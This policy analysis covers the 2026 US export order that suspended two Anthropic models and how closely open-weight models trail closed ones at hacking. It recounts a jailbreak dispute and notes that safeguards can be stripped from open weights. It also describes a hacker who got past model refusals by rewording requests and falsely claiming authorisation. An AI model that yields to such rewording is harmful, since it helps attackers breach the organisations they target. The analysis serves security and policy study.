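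At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

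On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

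| Who could use it | 9–12 June | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The public, in countries Anthropic serves | No customers | No customers | The public again, with a stricter filter |
| Mythos 5 | A small number of Project Glasswing partners | No customers | Selected US organisations | The same organisations, with others to follow |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and other public models | The public | The public | The public | The public |

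### Why everyone lost access

The order applied to anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful US resident, roughly 95% of the world's population. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply, because the order also covered a German engineer working in California.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. The company inspects identity documents in its verification programme, but it could not have done so for all its users in one evening. Business users were even harder to check. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many people reach a model indirectly, through sales software, programming tools or agents that pass requests to it. Anthropic might know which company owned an account without knowing who had typed a given request.

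A delay of a week or two might have let large customers sort out their own staff's access. The second letter partly solved the problem by exempting the foreign employees of approved organisations.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. It gave no evidence for this.

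David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on social media that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation and used export controls as a last resort. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. The public record doesn't show which account is more accurate.

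Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports a separate explanation from one unnamed source, who said officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. This would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards to bypass and relies on vetting its users. But Anthropic says officials never raised the suspicion with it, and nobody has published evidence.

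Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who did the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is a fair account of their view, weak safeguards are not a good explanation for the order.

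The government may have suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the strength of the model behind them. An official told Axios that the government had left other models alone because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It later found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Chinese military intelligence would therefore still have been able to identify those flaws without Fable 5.

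Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting its position. The company also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all frontier releases, because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to them.

Anthropic's argument about Amazon's finding is stronger than the government's, but the government could still reasonably worry about the next finding. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once, and Fable 5 has much more to unlock than a weaker model. However, the government's remedy doesn't address that worry very well. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked one technique and promised closer cooperation,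 neither of which rules out a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked for something similar in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what the criteria and evidence were, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

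In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the order the first use of export controls on access to an AI model. The Commerce Department had previously advised companies that letting foreigners use cloud software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that Lutnick cited a rule about particular countries and applied it to all foreigners. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

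### The terms of the return

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

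Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Early testing may catch some problems, but Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the government before launch, and that didn't prevent the dispute.

A shared measure of jailbreak severity might help more. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is close to marginal risk. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on it, since weaker models could match the result.

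### Which attackers the order could stop

Nearly every officer of a foreign intelligence service is a foreign national, so the order covered the people Lutnick was worried about. But it treated a Canadian nurse the same as a Russian spy, and it did not cover American criminals or disgruntled American employees. If attackers are as common among American users as among foreign ones, banning foreigners excludes no more attackers, on average, than banning the same number of users at random. Attackers are probably more common in some countries than in others, but the order did not distinguish between foreign countries.

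The attackers the order was meant to stop are also the most able to get around it. Anthropic already prohibited use of its products from within China when GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Claude Code for spying. A group that can get past a ban on its own country can probably also use an American identity. A nationality check would mainly hinder foreign amateurs, who have fewer ways to fake their nationality.

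Those amateurs could still use many other models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. An earlier version of Opus 4.8 had solved all of RAND's exercises. Fable 5 already passed risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so an attacker who couldn't bypass Fable 5's safeguards lost little beyond general programming help. The order most affected anyone with a serious jailbreak, and on 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal one.

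Defenders also lost access. Anthropic had announced Project Glasswing's international expansion only ten days before the order. US organisations on the government's list waited two weeks to regain Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners on 30 June. Axios reported that the loss had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities but did not quantify the damage. Mythos 5 had been available for only three days before the order, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. If those included Mythos Preview, Glasswing members still had a strong older version.

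The order also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

### The case for acting

The strongest argument for the order is its speed. Jassy reportedly raised his concerns on a Thursday, and by Friday night no customer could use either model. Kessler explained that such letters, unlike licence applications, don't need formal sign-off from other departments. Public rule-making can take months, which would be far too slow if attackers had a working jailbreak. Officials also had to act before anyone could be sure how serious the finding was.

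The shutdown worked because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are closed models. If Anthropic had published the weights, no order could have recalled them. A shutdown of a closed model can also be reversed if it proves unnecessary, and this one was reversed after about 18 days. Someone who thinks a serious jailbreak was even moderately likely could reasonably accept an interruption of that length.

This is a good argument for having the power to stop a model, but a weaker one for using that power this way. The government could have pressed for a new filter while letting vetted users keep Mythos 5, which was roughly its position by 26 June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that officials use blunt measures because they have no standard way to evaluate these risks and no proportionate remedies.

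Frequent use of such orders would also have a drawback. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly loose controls arm rivals, while overly strict ones push customers and other governments towards alternatives. He has seen this happen with night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption.

### Countries that depend on someone else's model

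*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), by two University of Surrey specialists, examines what the order means for other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the US and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. Most other states rent access. The June order showed that they can lose it quickly, and that a contract gives little protection when the law forbids the supplier to provide the service.

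A country whose defenders are cut off from the best models could still face AI-assisted attacks, because attackers can run open-weight models or use closed ones through ordinary accounts. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that a government can restore access selectively, as the US did on 26 June, and could ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the US.

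Even a wealthy country can't easily build its own frontier models. The UK has strong researchers, but its best-known AI company, DeepMind, belongs to the American company Alphabet. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most states not to try to match the leading developers. They recommend two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and an open-weight model stored and run within the country as a fallback. They estimate the domestic computing would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

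They also want governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. But such promises may not be enough. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the US, because it could not be certain of access to GPS.

The June order is good evidence that the US can revoke access, but it gives little reason to think that losing access leaves a country defenceless. A British company that lost Fable 5 could have moved to GPT-5.5 the same evening. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger lies mostly in the future, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. A second American supplier would not help if the US restricted several developers at once. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the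 government's request. Nobody lost a model they already relied on, but the restriction showed that the government's influence over access extended beyond Anthropic.

Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans shouldn't read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. He is probably right, since Americans lost the models too. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, drew the more practical lesson that others can shut off infrastructure they control. The order may be a one-off, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

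### Did attacks fall?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of cyberattacks before, during and after the suspension. Claims that the suspension prevented attacks, or that allies suffered more of them, are therefore conjecture. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries may turn to Chinese AI instead, which is also conjecture.

The order's effect would be hard to measure because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too short a time to establish how much attackers were using it. Anthropic detected no cyber misuse of these models up to August, so there may also have been almost none for the order to stop.

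The available counts are also so small that even a fall of a third would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. At the monthly rate Google recorded before August, attackers would have used six or seven zero-days in 18 days, and chance alone could easily produce anything from two to twelve.

The security company BforeAI identified 117 suspicious web domains in a campaign that impersonated the affected brands after the shutdown (*Fable, Claude, and Mythos Ban*, 2026). This shows that scammers responded to the news, but not whether losing the models made any attacker less capable.

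## Open-weight models: how far behind they are and what they cost

No government could suspend an open-weight model the way the US suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. How much this helps attackers depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones and what they cost to run.

### How AISI measures the lag

To measure the capability lag, AISI gives an open-weight model the same tests as a series of closed models, finds the closed model with a similar score, and counts the months between the two release dates. For its July 2026 comparison, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek, because each may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company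 network.

| Open-weight model | Test | Nearest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI estimated the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking.

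Both open-weight models did relatively worse on the long attack than on the short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suspects that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. AISI is more cautious because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

Open-weight models now trail closed models by fewer months, but they may be no closer in ability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. At that rate, a lag of 6 to 10 months means closed models can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Open-weight developers may be closing the same gap in less time because the whole field is progressing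 faster. The shorter lag still hurts defenders, because installing a security fix across a hospital takes as many weeks as it did in 2025.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July. The table combines its results with the more precise exploit scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

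| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Completed runs, of 10 | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
| Score on the exploit test | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Full exploits, of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

The exploit test, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It scores how far the model gets towards a full exploit, which would let an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 earned points for intermediate stages but never produced a full exploit. If the 41 tasks are typical of such flaws, its true success rate could be as high as about 9%, but it is clearly far below the leading models' rates.

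The testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which stay on in the public versions. The assessment therefore compares what the models can do, and an ordinary user would get less help from the closed models than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so someone who can't get past a closed model's filters might get further with Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model. For that person, the practical lag could be much shorter than the measured one, or zero.

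UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run, so their overall rating of its cyber ability comes from the exploit test alone. Kimi K3's single completed run is still important because it came less than four months after Mythos Preview's first completed run, and Kimi K3's weights were about to become public. But Kimi K3 was less reliable, averaging 17 steps compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

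Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking tests, and The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may explain why. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn from few examples of hacking at that level. If this is right, safeguards on a closed model limit direct misuse and also slow the spread of its abilities to other models. The evidence is circumstantial, and Fable 5 had been public for only about 18 days in total when Kimi K3 came out. Any copying from Fable must therefore have been quick, although Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer.

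### The autumn models

By mid-September Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could in April. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They published this work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also report that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

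The security research company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This standard is generous because a model that succeeds once in many attempts gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time.

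Epoch AI's index of cyber ability shows a slightly longer lag than AISI's short tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. On general ability, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Open-weight models therefore seem to be further behind on hacking than on other work. The Decoder's distillation theory would predict this difference, but it would also appear if Chinese developers had put less effort into security skills.

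Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, suggests that a company can close this gap quickly. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before the open release. On Moonshot's own exploit test, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for Kimi K3, which was three months older. Removing the material therefore eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

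Removing data is still a better protection than training a model to refuse. Someone with the weights can often undo refusals easily, but to restore a missing skill they would have to find suitable training material and pay for more training. But attackers can also pick another model. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so Moonshot's restraint did little to limit the capabilities anyone could download.

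AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, has the newest measurement of the lag. AISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than "The Last Ones". Claude Mythos 5 came out in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half months later, in October, and published its weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. In July it had not known whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and this result shows that at least one did.

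Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on Doing Life, a small company network, in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, either model could be quite a lot better than the other without the test showing it. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards disabled, while Kimi ran as released and refused nothing.

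Doing Life has antivirus software on every machine but, like AISI's earlier ranges, no human defenders. Neither model solved Zero Energy, the hardest range. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already solved it, although their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time, according to AISI. So by the time an open-weight model matched Mythos 5, the best closed models were well ahead again.

### What a run costs

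The open-weight models in AISI's July comparison were cheaper than the closed models they matched, and V4-Pro was dramatically cheaper.

| Models compared | One range run of 100 million tokens | Each short task solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / GLM-5.2 | About $85 / $46 | $15.17 / $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 / DeepSeek V4-Pro | About $85 / $1.19 | $12.50 / $0.28 |

The figures in the last column cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. They leave out harder tasks that the open-weight model sometimes fails, so they show only how cheaply it does tasks it solves reliably.

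On harder tasks, an attacker cares about the cost per success, roughly the price of a run divided by the success rate. At AISI's prices, one run on Opus 4.5 costs as much as 71 runs on V4-Pro. If V4-Pro had a 1% chance of completing an attack, 71 runs would give it about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the attack included a step that V4-Pro could never do, all 71 runs would fail. In a real network, dozens of failed attempts would also give defenders many chances to notice the attack.

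Martin reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If that covers only the successful run, and failed runs cost the same, the expected cost per success is $140 at a success rate of three in ten. On the harder version of the network, where the success rate was one in ten, it would be $420 if each run still cost $42. Both amounts are within the $1,000 budget of an amateur on RAND's scale.

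AISI's July estimates use the prices that DeepSeek and Z.ai advertise for their own services. Those services can monitor their customers, so an attacker who pays the $1.19 price doesn't get the privacy that makes open weights attractive. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts and warns that real costs may differ.

An attacker who wants no supervision has to run the model on hardware they control, and the strongest open-weight models are huge. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, about 44 times the memory of a good desktop computer with 64 gigabytes. Although the download may be free, a machine that can run the model at a useful speed costs far more than an amateur can afford.

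An attacker can rent a server big enough to run a large open-weight model, and the cost per attack depends on how busy they keep it. As a made-up example, suppose the server costs $100 an hour and an attack takes ten hours. A single attack would cost $1,000, but 20 attacks running at the same time would cost $50 each if the server could handle them all. Self-hosting therefore suits a criminal group with a steady supply of targets much better than a hobbyist. A hobbyist could run a smaller model at home, but it would perform worse.

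### Why abilities spread

Open-weight releases speed up the spread of AI capabilities, which would happen anyway. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a model's performance as a function of how much money its developer spends on computing power for training. As chips get cheaper and algorithms need less computing, the investment needed for any given performance falls, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). Any given investment also buys better performance (the performance effect). The developers with the most money therefore keep reaching new capabilities first, even as their older ones spread.

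Training costs can fall very fast. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for this kind of task halved every nine months and that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together, these rates halve the cost about every six and a half months, which would cut a $1,000 cost to about $6 over four years, close to the actual drop.

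Even at that speed, falling costs alone would take a long time to help an amateur. If, for illustration, a frontier model cost $1 billion to train and that cost also halved every six and a half months, a company with half the money would have to wait six and a half months to train an equally good model. A group with $1 million would have to wait more than five years, and someone with $1,000 nearly eleven. But if the company with $500 million published its weights, everyone else would also wait only six and a half months, and would pay only to run the model. The lag AISI measures therefore depends mainly on how quickly the best-funded open-weight developers can catch up, not on what attackers could build themselves.

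Pilz and colleagues also describe performance ceilings. Once a model does a task almost perfectly, a better model adds little, and followers can catch up with the leader. But in a contest between opponents, even a slight advantage can decide who wins. Hacking includes both situations. Breaking into a server with no password takes only competence, so an open-weight model may already do it as well as any other. To break into a well-maintained system whose defenders use frontier models, an attacker may need a model at least as good as theirs.

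### Novices, criminals and states

Pilz and colleagues sort developers by how much computing power they can afford and do not discuss hackers in detail, but the two effects they describe help explain what open weights change for different attackers.

A novice gains mainly from the access effect. Opus 4.6 was one of two models to solve all of RAND's hacking exercises, and GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's short tasks four months later. A novice whose Claude account is banned can therefore switch to a similarly skilled model through any company that hosts it. This weakens the idea that bans work well against people who depend on an agent for their skill.

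Open-weight models may still give novices a fairly small advantage over existing closed models, because closed models have not always been strict. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the security writer Tom Uren (2026) describes the beginner who breached 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request to sound less aggressive and repeated that the work was authorised. Uren thinks the hacker could now get the same results from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally, though this is his judgement and not a test result. If he is right, open-weight models give attackers the largest advantage where closed models' safeguards have become strong.

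Criminal groups probably gain the most from open weights. They can afford to rent hardware, they make enough attempts to keep it in use, and they lose money when a provider closes their accounts. A group that runs its own copy can remove the model's refusals once and keep selling the altered version to others. Criminals also tend to attack the easiest targets, so a model a few months behind the frontier is often good enough.

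For a state agency, secrecy may matter more than access. An intelligence service that directs a closed model reveals its targets and methods to a foreign company, as GTG-1002 did to Anthropic. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it can keep that information to itself. It also has the staff to adapt a model and the budget to run many copies. But its most important targets are usually well defended, so it has the strongest reason to want a better model than the ones anyone can download, whether by stealing weights or by working with a developer at home. Cheaper models help states as well as novices, and there is no reason to expect the difference in ability between the two groups to disappear.

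### What defenders gain

Defenders can use open-weight models when closed ones are unsuitable. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in July after a closed model had refused to help. Someone analysing a break-in has to show the model real attack code, which a filter is likely to block. They may also be handling stolen personal data that they shouldn't send to another company.

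Users don't have to apply for access to open-weight models. An independent researcher who can't qualify for the upper tiers of Anthropic's verification programme can download Kimi K3.1 Pro the same day, and no export order can revoke that copy. Uren notes that researchers are getting better at finding software flaws with open-weight models, even when those models trail the frontier. Developers also publish open-weight models made for defence, such as Cisco's Antares, which looks for vulnerabilities in code.

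Licence conditions may affect honest users more than attackers, because a ransomware gang can ignore terms that a hospital's security supplier would have to respect. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes how Moonshot published the full weights but put commercial obligations on some companies that offer the model as a service.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, calls that overstated. He told The Next Web that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument fits a technology company that can build a new defence overnight and share it with its customers. Papadatos's objection applies to the many organisations that must wait for a supplier, a budget or a quiet weekend before they change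 anything, and automated attacks have mostly hit organisations like these.

### Is a few months' delay worth having?

Uren argued in June that keeping dangerous models away from attackers was "an unwinnable battle". He said governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their own desk, and should put more effort into better security than into strict safeguards and export bans. He conceded at the time that attackers could not simply ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign. A month later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack unaided. In November, a model comparable to Mythos 5 was available to download, though the hardware needed to run it would not fit on a desk.

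His forecast has therefore held up well, but the delay may still have been useful. Finding a flaw, fixing it and getting most users to install the fix takes about two months, a rough estimate based on Anthropic's and Verizon's figures. A lag of four to seven months allows two or three rounds of this before attackers can download a comparable model. Fasano and colleagues make a similar case for Project Glasswing. This argument is weakened because defenders fixed flaws much more slowly than they found them, and a longer lag won't help organisations that don't install updates.

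Defenders get a similar lead with each new generation of models, as long as closed developers stay ahead. Those with approved access to the newest closed model can look for flaws that the best downloadable model can't yet find. Pilz and colleagues recommend using the leading models for defence in this way, but warn that it may fail where attack is inherently easier. They give biotechnology as a possible example, because a weaker model might help someone design a toxin faster than a stronger one could design a cure. AISI's lag figures cover only hacking, so they don't show how much time defenders would have in biology.

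Restricting a particular model becomes less useful once people can download a comparable one. Withholding Mythos 5 from the public delayed attackers while they had nothing comparable to download. Now that they can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, safeguards on models of that level block fewer attackers and still inconvenience defenders. Developers could reasonably relax some restrictions once an open-weight model has caught up, as long as they check that it has caught up in the relevant skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, but that doesn't establish that it is as good at finding zero-days.

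A developer that starts with a restricted release can widen access later if little harm follows, but once it publishes the weights it can't restrict access again, even if the model turns out to be dangerous. The danger can also grow after release, because other people can improve the scaffolding or train the model further. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Uncertainty about the harm is therefore a good reason to wait before publishing weights, even for someone who expects the benefits to outweigh it.

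Moonshot offered both of its models through its own service shortly before publishing the weights. For Kimi K3, the planned gap was 11 days. That was long enough for two governments to make a preliminary assessment, which found that the safeguards didn't prevent attacks, and Moonshot published the weights anyway. A gap of a few months would allow proper testing and some repairs, but everyone else would have to wait. Chinese developers may not want to give their rivals that time, and the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models so far.

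Defenders at least have some warning. Martin reports that the NCSC thinks today's best closed models are "likely" to have open-weight equivalents in 2027, which on the agency's scale means a 55–75% chance. Based on AISI's figures, the window may be narrower. If the lag stays between four and seven months, counting from AISI's report of 1 December, a model that can solve Zero Energy will become available for anyone to download between April and July.
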